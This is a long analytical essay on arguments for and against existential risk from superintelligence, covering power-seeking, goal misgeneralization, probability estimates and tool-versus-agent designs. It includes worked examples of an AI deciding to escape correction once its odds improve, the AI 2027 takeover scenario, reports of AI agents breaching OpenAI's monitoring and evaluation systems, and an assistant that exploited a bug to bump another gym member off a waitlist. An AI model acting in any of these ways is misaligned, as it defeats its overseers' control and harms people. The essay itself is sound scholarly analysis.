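People who fear superintelligence have to show more than that somebody could build one. They also have to explain why it would pursue something its makers didn't intend, why it wouldn't let them correct it, and how it would win if they tried. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to". The three men run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and they were answering critics who had told them that their work would destroy the world. No single text does represent everyone's view, but most versions of the argument share five premises:

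1. People can build systems much more capable than humans.
2. High capability is compatible with almost any goal.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to survive, gain resources and resist correction.
4. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
5. Such a system could prevail over human resistance.

Anyone who accepts all five has reason to expect disaster by default, but not proof, because a system might still end up with goals that people can live with. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think the title is literally true of any superintelligence built with present methods.

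### Machines that design better machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for the first premise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

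"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the process can also slow down and stop. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as the effort put into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving further. Suppose an AI does all of a company's research and takes 12 months to double its own research ability. It then works twice as fast, but the next doubling may take more work than the last.

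| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

The top row shows the explosion, in which all the doublings happen within 24 months of the start, however many there are. Physical limits would end it at some point. When each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, growth is steady, and when it takes three times as much, progress slows until it almost stops.

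In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to expect something closer to the bottom of the table. Researchers find the easy ideas early, so later ones take more work. A process with many steps can't go much faster than its slowest step. Energy and chips are finite, and in many fields exponentially more computing produces only steady gains in performance. Thorstad adds that growth would have to continue through many doublings to leave people far behind, so a few fast doublings would be weak evidence that it will.

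Computer chips are the usual evidence that ideas get harder to find. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of chips takes over 18 times the research staff it took in the early 1970s. This weakens Good's argument less than it seems to. If density doubled about every two years for four decades, there were about 20 doublings, and each took only about 15 per cent more work than the one before. An increase that small would belong near the top of the table if doubling the density of chips also doubled an AI's research ability. The actual gain in research ability is probably much smaller, and estimates of what would double it are rough.

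Bottlenecks look like the stronger objection. If AI researchers spent half their time thinking and the other half waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips, infinitely fast thinking would only double their pace. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, but they would still have to wait for the rest.

The first premise doesn't require an intelligence explosion, though. Companies already use AI for much of their own coding, and The Korea Times reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect roughly $760 billion of capital spending this year. Ordinary progress with that much investment might also produce superintelligence, only later. An explosion would mainly reduce the time people have to notice a problem and respond.

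### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence can keep rising

Steven Pinker has a more basic doubt about whether "much more intelligent than people" means anything definite. Annoyed by some of Pinker's posts about AI, Scott Alexander challenged him on X on 20 September 2026 to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", but maintained that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous.

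Alexander replied with his own open letter, which quotes an argument from Pinker's letter. Pinker argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an omniscient machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

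Alexander says he needs nothing so philosophical. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will eventually surpass people. He repeats the comparison with size he used against Narayanan and Kapoor. He also cites evidence that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on a given benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. He accepts that improvement will eventually level off but sees no good reason for this to happen just below the human level.

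He also reviews Pinker's record. Language models had failed to work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then another. In a 2022 discussion, Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. According to the summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker's letter concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

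Alexander clearly has the stronger case on whether models keep getting better across the board. The 80 per cent figure needs some care, because companies train each larger model on more of everything, so scores in unrelated subjects would tend to rise together anyway. None of this evidence answers the part of Pinker's objection about observation and experiment. The Korea Times makes a point similar to Pinker's using the example of Samuel Langley, who in 1903 had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft crashed, while the Wrights succeeded through constant correction. AI has done best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where feedback comes quickly and answers are clearly right or wrong. Defeating humanity isn't much like those fields, and a machine would get few chances to practise.

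### Cleverness and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, which is a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that raise its score. If a programmer flips one sign in the code, the same search will find the moves that lose fastest. The thesis is meant to counter the assumption, often made even by people who expect superintelligence, that anything so intelligent would see that killing everyone is wrong.

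The thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that training produces goals at random, or that a murderous goal is as likely as a decent one.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders mean human-like general intelligence when they explain how machines could overtake us, and this includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. But when they defend orthogonality, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence alone would make a machine superintelligent, and a machine with general intelligence might reject its goal.

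The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that a machine can reflect on its goals, but it has to judge them by some standard, and the only standard it has comes from those same goals. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers dropping that goal, it will conclude that doing so would mean fewer paperclips.

This seems right for a system with one clear goal. People do sometimes abandon their deepest aims after reflection, perhaps because they found that their aims conflicted. A language model that has learned from thousands of years of moral argument may also have conflicting aims, which would make its eventual goals harder to predict. Müller and Cannon have a good objection to the idea of a superintelligence with a fixed and stupid goal, but one whose goals might change unpredictably isn't obviously safer.

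### Why a machine might seek power

Bostrom's 2012 paper also set out the modern version of instrumental convergence. He listed five things that would help achieve a wide range of final goals: survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Pinker has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* objected that this misses the argument, since power can be useful to a machine that doesn't enjoy it.

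In a simple case, a program can go left, where an operator switches it off, or right, where it can choose among three other outcomes. If being switched off counts as one outcome and each of the four outcomes has a random value, the best one will be on the right three times out of four. With 99 outcomes on the right, the figure is 99 per cent. Alex Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

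But the theorem concerns perfect choices in pursuit of random goals, whereas trained models choose imperfectly and their goals aren't random. Turner has since warned against reading too much into it. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner still shares many concerns about doom but thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected.

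The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions Bostrom's argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He gave imaginary agents random desires and used decision theory to work out which choices they would tend to favour. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more choices open for later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. A defender of Bostrom's argument can answer that a machine has to stay switched on to keep its choices open, and that money and computing power give it many more choices. This is true of most long projects, but not of a short task such as booking a train ticket in ten minutes.

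*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states what seems to be the most defensible form of the premise. Resources, continued operation and freedom of action could be useful to a system even if it doesn't value them for themselves, but whether it pursues them depends on the system and its constraints.

An agent's constraints can determine whether it should cooperate with its operators. Suppose that an agent cares only about finishing its task. If it lets its operators correct it, it has an 80 per cent chance of finishing. If it tries to escape, it has a 10 per cent chance of getting away and finishing, and otherwise they delete it. It should therefore cooperate. If its chance of escaping and finishing rises to 95 per cent, it should try to escape, even though its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom calls this kind of change a treacherous turn. It makes good behaviour by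 weak systems poor evidence about how strong ones will behave, but it also suggests that operators gain a lot by making escape difficult.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, thinks developers should avoid building such agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, traces the danger to the combination of intelligence with agency, meaning the pursuit of goals in the world. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about what it observes and estimate how likely various answers are, without trying to bring anything about. It might also check other systems' plans and block the risky ones. If this works, an AI could be highly intelligent without having a motive to seek power. The proposal's weakness is that customers want AI that does work for them, and a short program is enough to turn a model into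 an agent.

### Goals that training did not intend

A machine that sought power only to do what people wanted would be much less worrying, so the argument also needs some reason to think that training produces the wrong goals. Small experiments provide some evidence that it can. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained a program on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program usually ran past it to the end. It was still good at running and jumping, but it had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

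Once Langosco and colleagues knew about the problem, the fix was easy. They put the coin in other places during some of the training, and the mistake became much rarer. A defender of the tool view will say engineering always works like this. Those who see an existential risk reply that the researchers knew where the coin was, while a developer who wants a system to be honest when nobody is checking has no simple way to put that situation into the training.

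Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left humans with a taste for sweetness, and humans later invented calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with similarly odd preferences, which nobody could have predicted and which it could satisfy better without us. Bengio, Hinton and 23 others made the milder claim in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that developers didn't yet know how to make advanced systems reliably pursue intended goals.

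But evolution is a rather unfair comparison. It had no mechanism for detecting a taste for sugar in a person's mind and adjusting the next generation. Developers can test a model thousands of times and change it, and they start with a model that has learned from human writing what people usually mean. The charge in Barnett and colleagues' title also has some force. No observation can count against the theory if bad behaviour shows that AI is dangerous and good behaviour shows only that it is waiting for a chance to behave badly. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer this by saying what they would accept as evidence, such as a method for reading goals from a model's parameters that worked on models with deliberately hidden goals.

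Two writers for Breakthrough Journal, who disclaim any expertise in AI, think misalignment is an incoherent idea. People call a model misaligned when it obeys, by helping to make a bioweapon, and also when it disobeys, by breaking into a website to solve a problem. The writers add that humanity has no single will for a machine to align with. Separate words for the two kinds of failure would help. But developers can intend a model to follow some orders and refuse others, and we don't need a theory of humanity's will to see that in both examples the model did something its developers had not intended.

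### Whether it could win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with superintelligence to a chess game against the program Stockfish. An amateur can predict that he will lose without being able to predict Stockfish's moves. They therefore see no need to say exactly how an AI would defeat humanity, and think any method they described would probably be cruder than the real one.

Chess is a favorable example for showing that greater intelligence wins, because both sides start with equal armies and can see the whole board. A computer that starts without enough of its pieces loses, however well it plays. The Korea Times uses the example of the Manhattan Project instead. Los Alamos had some of the best physicists who ever lived, but the historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that it accounted for only 4 per cent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that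 produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Richard Hanania has also written about diminishing returns to intelligence, as he recalls in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

One possible answer is that people built those plants on other people's orders, mostly without knowing what they were for. A machine with money could hire workers too. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, gives a different answer. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes passages from its darker ending, in which the AI seems to be aligned and brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. It covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans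 get in its way, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

In this story, the AI gets round the bottlenecks because people have let it build its own industrial base. That makes the ending more believable, but it also makes the outcome depend on people handing over factories, laboratories and weapons because the AI has behaved well. People may well do so, since it would make them rich, but they would also have years in which to refuse.

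Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the case for extinction needs a further argument. In the chain they describe, some AI-driven harm spreads widely, attempts to stop it fail, it becomes a disaster for civilisation, and then every attempt at survival and recovery fails. People live in many different places and circumstances, so evidence for the early steps is not evidence for the last one. A permanent loss of human control requires less. It could happen without any deaths, through gradual delegation, if people lost every realistic way of taking the authority back. Pinker's ridicule of scenarios involving drones and bioweapons does not address that possibility.

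### Multiplying the premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to quantify an argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He divided the argument for disaster by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
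|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
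| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's initial estimate was about 5 per cent, but in a May 2022 note he said it had risen to more than 10 per cent.

Because he multiplies the numbers, halving any one of them halves the result. Someone who thinks humanity would probably contain the problem, and so lowers the fifth row from 40 per cent to 20, gets about 2.6 per cent. Raising the first row to 95 per cent, which may seem reasonable after five years of rapid progress, gives 7.5 per cent.

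Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to estimate the risk themselves. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent (Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Soares). The reviewers were well informed and had all read the same long report. Dividing the question into parts let them see which parts they disagreed about, but didn't make them agree.

Pinker thinks the whole problem with the case for AI risk is its long chain of reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and proceed by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Each extra claim a story depends on does make it less likely.

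Yudkowsky and others make the opposite complaint, that splitting a danger into many steps makes it look smaller than it is. One reason is that the steps may share a cause. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of four steps towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who treats the steps as independent gives each a 50 per cent chance, multiplies, and gets about 6 per cent for all four. The right answer is about 33 per cent, because if alignment is hard, the steps will tend to happen together.

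Carlsmith formally avoids this mistake, because each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier claims being true. Estimating probabilities this way is harder. At the fifth row, a reader has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and then judge what would happen next. She might conclude that AI was winning, or that people would by then be frightened enough to shut much of it down.

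A chain also leaves out other routes to the same end, such as a dictator's deliberate use of AI. A writer can also apply the same method to a good outcome. If a good future requires six things to go right, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is only 26 per cent. Soares tends to argue in this direction. The arithmetic is equally sound both ways, so the result depends mostly on what the writer decides has to happen for things to go well or badly.

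### What the percentages are worth

Most of the figures in the news, including Hubinger's of more than 10 per cent within a decade, are given without a calculation. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" when asked about it on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. In late 2024 Hinton had put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years. Earlier that year he had explained that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, but he gave a lower number because other people he respected thought the risk was smaller. Pinker reports that Alexander has given estimates of both one in five and one in three.

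Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024). The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The average was higher, at 15 to 20 per cent, because some respondents gave very high figures.

Michael Vermeer, of the research institute RAND, is among those who object that such numbers aren't forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor made the objection at length in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Estimates of extinction by AI rest only on personal judgement, because there are no past cases and no tested theory.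 Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* mocks such estimates by claiming a 2 per cent chance that blogs will bring the planets into alignment, and saying that people should therefore take blogs more seriously.

Experience can't do much to correct such judgements either. We can check a weather forecaster who says "10 per cent" by counting how often it rains. But if one person puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent, humanity's survival would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because survival is just 1.1 times as likely under that estimate as under the higher one. Survey answers can also be unstable. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked the same thing about every *occupation*,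 the date was 2116.

Forecasters with a proven record give much lower figures for extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. But the superforecasters earned their record on questions about politics and economics over a year or two, and they have underestimated how fast AI would progress. They expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but one did so in 2025.

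A figure like Hubinger's is evidence that an informed person takes the danger seriously, but very weak evidence of how large the danger is. Stating it may still be useful, because "more than 10 per cent" shows that he disagrees sharply with someone who says one in a thousand, whereas either of them could have said "a real possibility". But multiplying the figure by eight billion lives would not give a measurement of the expected loss of life.

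Pinker suggested in his letter that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and some steps in the argument that AI is dangerous yield such predictions. People can check whether AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, or whether a method for detecting hidden goals works on models whose goals the testers already know. A forecaster's record on those questions would give us a better reason to trust or ignore her estimate of the probability of extinction.

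## The view that the danger lies in future systems, not present ones

Someone can accept the argument that superintelligence could threaten humanity and still use ChatGPT without fearing for humanity. The argument concerns a machine that could overcome human resistance, and nobody has built one. Many people therefore think that present AI is a tool, that a far more capable successor could be an existential threat, and that governments should treat them differently.

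*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, states this position clearly. It describes AI systems, even superintelligent ones, as tools with no purposes of their own, but warns that people can give a tool the wrong task. A narrow system with a badly specified task can do damage only in its own domain, whereas a superintelligent one could do damage almost anywhere. The commentary therefore considers it extremely risky to build superintelligence before researchers make progress on alignment. But it also considers superintelligence a remote prospect, and argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms.

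Some of the evidence that the danger is "remote" now looks weaker. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. AI companies now use AI for much of their own coding, which is a large part of that research. Brookings also cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. They may have been right, but companies can also change their methods, so the survey doesn't show that general intelligence is far off. The claim that today's systems can't end humanity doesn't depend on either piece of evidence.

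Others also separate tools from dangerous systems, but draw the line in different places. The Indian Express (2026) reported an interview in which Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, distinguished controllable "tool" AI, which helps with tasks such as research, from uncontrollable autonomous systems, which would be dangerous whichever country developed them first. He described an incident in which a swarm of AI agents breached monitoring and evaluation systems at OpenAI, and he wants people to take evidence of systems acting autonomously as seriously as the intelligence warnings before 9/11. In *AI is a tool, not an agent*, Narain Batra describes generative AI as "domesticated" for now in services and assistants, but he considers superintelligence inevitable and hopes guardrails will keep it under human control. The difference matters for policy because governments might wait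 if they place the danger at some future date, even though they could already check for dangerous systems if the danger depends on the kind of system.

### How long people can wait

The usual case for waiting is that humanity will pass several checkpoints on the way to disaster and could change course at each one. Swoboda and colleagues list five. People would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let the system access weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.

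This shows only that people could prevent the disaster, not that they can wait until the first checkpoint is near before acting. Swoboda and colleagues put most of their hope in the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, and they point out that this checkpoint helps only if people recognise they have reached it and then agree to stop.

Recognition may be hard because models have sometimes gained abilities that their developers hadn't predicted, and methods for looking inside a model can give plausible but wrong explanations. Part of the first problem may come from how researchers score tests, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a test asks for ten-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time will answer about 11 per cent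 of the questions correctly. At 95 per cent per digit, it will answer about 60 per cent correctly. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improved fairly smoothly. Better measurement would therefore make some checkpoints easier to see, but it wouldn't help with events that nobody is watching for. According to The Indian Express, Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI did, although the agents belonged to OpenAI.

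Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, and they expect companies to behave no better when more money is at stake. But no accident had prompted that letter, and companies may respond differently to a break-in than to a petition. The companies have since promised to bring in outside safety evaluators, which Harris called a step in the right direction.

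The ozone layer is an encouraging precedent for the middle position. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and only two years later governments agreed to limit the gases under the Montreal Protocol. They could act that quickly partly because chemists had spent the previous decade working out what was happening. The checkpoint would have been much less useful if the research had started only after the damage was visible.

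Brookings discusses an illustration in which somebody pours water into the empty bed of Lake Michigan, starting with an ounce and doubling the amount every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing to see. After 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. Brookings thinks such examples mislead people about AI, because exponential growth in a finite system has to stop and may be stopping already. That is fair, but planning a response requires knowing whether growth will stop before or after AI becomes dangerous. If an international agreement took eight years to negotiate and enforce, a government that began work when the water reached 40 feet would finish three years after the lake was full.

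This view is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't justify neglecting present harms. Brookings wants research on misalignment in today's models to continue, partly because it may give clues about more capable ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to divide money and attention.

### Designs that leave out the agent

Deciding whether to build a superintelligence would be much easier if people could have most of the benefits without a machine that acts on its own. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for ignoring this possibility. His example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was Google Maps, which has no incentive to trick a driver. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and she can ask for another if she dislikes it.

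Karnofsky's "tool AI" would work the same way. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would do best on some measure, but the tool shows the result to a person instead of carrying the action out. In the short program that turns a model into an agent, a programmer would replace the line that carries out the action with one that displays it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could already run this way and that people should expect the same of artificial general intelligence.

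The person reading the display is the weak point. The advice may be correct but omit a drawback she would have cared about, and after a thousand good suggestions she may stop checking. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, raises a stranger problem. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, the tool is one of those resources. The best plan may well be to put the tool in charge, and that could be honest advice.

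In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed dividing the work among many systems, an approach he calls "comprehensive AI services". His main example is a translation system, which takes in a text, produces another and stops. Greater knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any human has might improve its translations, but it would have no use for money or for continuing to run after finishing the document. This directly challenges instrumental convergence, since a system with a short, bounded task would gain little from gathering power, however intelligent it is.

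Drexler also separated development from use. A translation system doesn't retrain itself. Other systems help developers build the next version, which the developers can test before releasing it. AI research could still speed itself up, as I. J. Good imagined, but the improvement would happen across an industry of limited systems, not within a single machine that rewrites itself. Drexler concluded that a self-improving general agent would offer customers little that they couldn't get from services. He still saw risks in services, which could help people with bad intentions and make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

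Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" would be a single powerful system that predicts but doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that weighs rival theories by their probability instead of relying only on the most likely one. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, implies that a new drug is harmless, and a rival, with a probability of 10 per cent, implies that it kills one patient in five. The system should report a 2 per cent risk of death, while a system that relied only on the more likely theory would report none.

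Even a system that only makes predictions can influence the world, because an election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. *AI Safety*, a September 2026 paper, describes a related training rule under which the system doesn't gain or lose from the effects of its predictions, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

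A predictor of this kind could also supervise agents. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate layer permits the action only if they fall within safety thresholds. Setting these thresholds would be difficult. If each action were allowed up to a one in 100,000 chance of serious harm, a company whose agents took a million actions a day could still have ten serious accidents daily. An agent could also reach a harmful result through steps that each look harmless, so the predictor would have to evaluate whole plans.

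Bengio has since worked on a mathematical argument that the predictor itself would be safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among the predictors that training could start from, and training does not reward them. The proof depends on its assumptions about how training works, and experience with large models will have to show whether they hold.

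It also covers only dangers that arise inside the predictor. Someone could still ask the predictor what to do next to achieve a goal, do that, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would turn the predictor into an agent, and they want security measures and laws to prevent that.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled, but it can only drive. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but it has no other use and takes no actions. Aguirre would let developers keep improving systems like these but stop them from building any system with high levels of all three properties.

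This needs no new science and would still allow a lot of useful AI, including much of its use in medicine. But autonomy, generality and intelligence all come in degrees. Autonomy is also the easiest to add, since a customer can take a general and intelligent model that regulators have already approved and run it in a loop.

### Why people build agents anyway

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave the best-known objection to all such designs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. He makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence.

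The economic argument is that customers want results rather than advice. Users of a navigation app would rather be driven to their destination than given directions. A person who approves each action also becomes a bigger obstacle as the machine gets faster. Branwen describes how this happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they chose among moves it suggested. From about 2007, human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

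Branwen's more surprising argument is about intelligence. He thinks agents will be better even at answering questions, because learning involves choosing which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. For example, doctors comparing five drugs could give each to the same number of patients, but they can learn as much from a smaller trial if they watch the results and assign more patients to the drugs that are hard to tell apart. An agent can make such choices, and it can answer the question directly when none would help, so Branwen thinks that with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool.

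He also doubts that Google Maps is as passive as Karnofsky made it sound. Drivers act on its directions, which changes the traffic and can make it worse for everyone. This effect is real, but it doesn't show that Google Maps resists correction.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that engineers can't produce docile tools just by wanting to, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. If that is true of all effective training, Scientist AI won't work either. But the evidence comes from models that companies deliberately trained to complete tasks, so we can't infer much from it about a system trained only to predict.

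As of 2026, Branwen's economic prediction looks right. Companies build agents because customers pay for them. Karnofsky's expectation that general AI would run as a tool by default has not held up well. He had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and said the world would then need security measures to stop anyone from launching unsafe ones. That still makes sense, but it relies on enforcement rather than on a natural preference for tools.

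Drexler's forecast has proved more accurate. A customer typically gives an agent a limited job, such as fixing a program, and the AI company trains the next model separately. But Drexler expected many specialised systems, whereas a few general models now write code, translate and do research. If thousands of agents run on the same model, they will share its faults, so using one to check another gives less protection.

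The evidence for Branwen's argument about intelligence is mixed. Language models get most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no action. Training that rewards them for solving problems, which is much closer to what he had in mind, has since improved them a great deal, especially in mathematics and coding.

None of this shows that agents must escape control, since customers presumably want agents that behave. But customers may care less about harm to other people. The Indian Express describes a case in Australia in which a user asked an AI assistant to book a popular gym class. The assistant exploited a software bug and removed another member from the waiting list, which the user hadn't told it to do.

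Because agents have spread, the middle position's claim that "present AI is a tool" now needs a qualification. Present systems already have a good deal of autonomy and generality. If they can't threaten humanity, that is because they still lack some abilities and their operators still restrict them, and both can change without a new kind of machine.

### Existential risk without superintelligence

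The position also assumes that an existential catastrophe would require something like a superintelligence. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND is among those who doubt this. Swoboda and colleagues cite his suggestion that AI could cause a slow-moving disaster by making existing problems worse.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A "decisive" risk is the risk of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An "accumulative" risk builds up through many smaller harms that interact. In her scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights weaken societies over the years, until a shock they would once have survived causes permanent collapse.

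Moderate harms can add up. Suppose that a society faces five kinds of crisis, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and that it can cope with two at once but not three. If the crises are independent, the chance of three or more in the same year is about 0.9 per cent. If AI doubles the chance of each crisis to 20 per cent, the chance of three or more rises to about 5.8 per cent, more than six times as high. It would be higher still if one crisis tended to set off another, as Kasirzadeh expects.

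But overload need not lead to extinction. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and economic collapse, often within a few decades, and Kasirzadeh needs to explain why they wouldn't this time. The account may also be too broad. Inequality, bad schools and corrupt courts all weaken societies, and if every such weakness counts as an existential risk, the term no longer helps anyone set priorities. The accumulative view is most convincing where someone can show that a particular harm damages a society's means of recovery, for instance by destroying people's ability to agree on what has happened.

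*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, better explains why the loss might be permanent. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In rich countries, roughly half of tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, most of it on wages. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could fund itself by taxing a few companies and would have less to fear from a strike.

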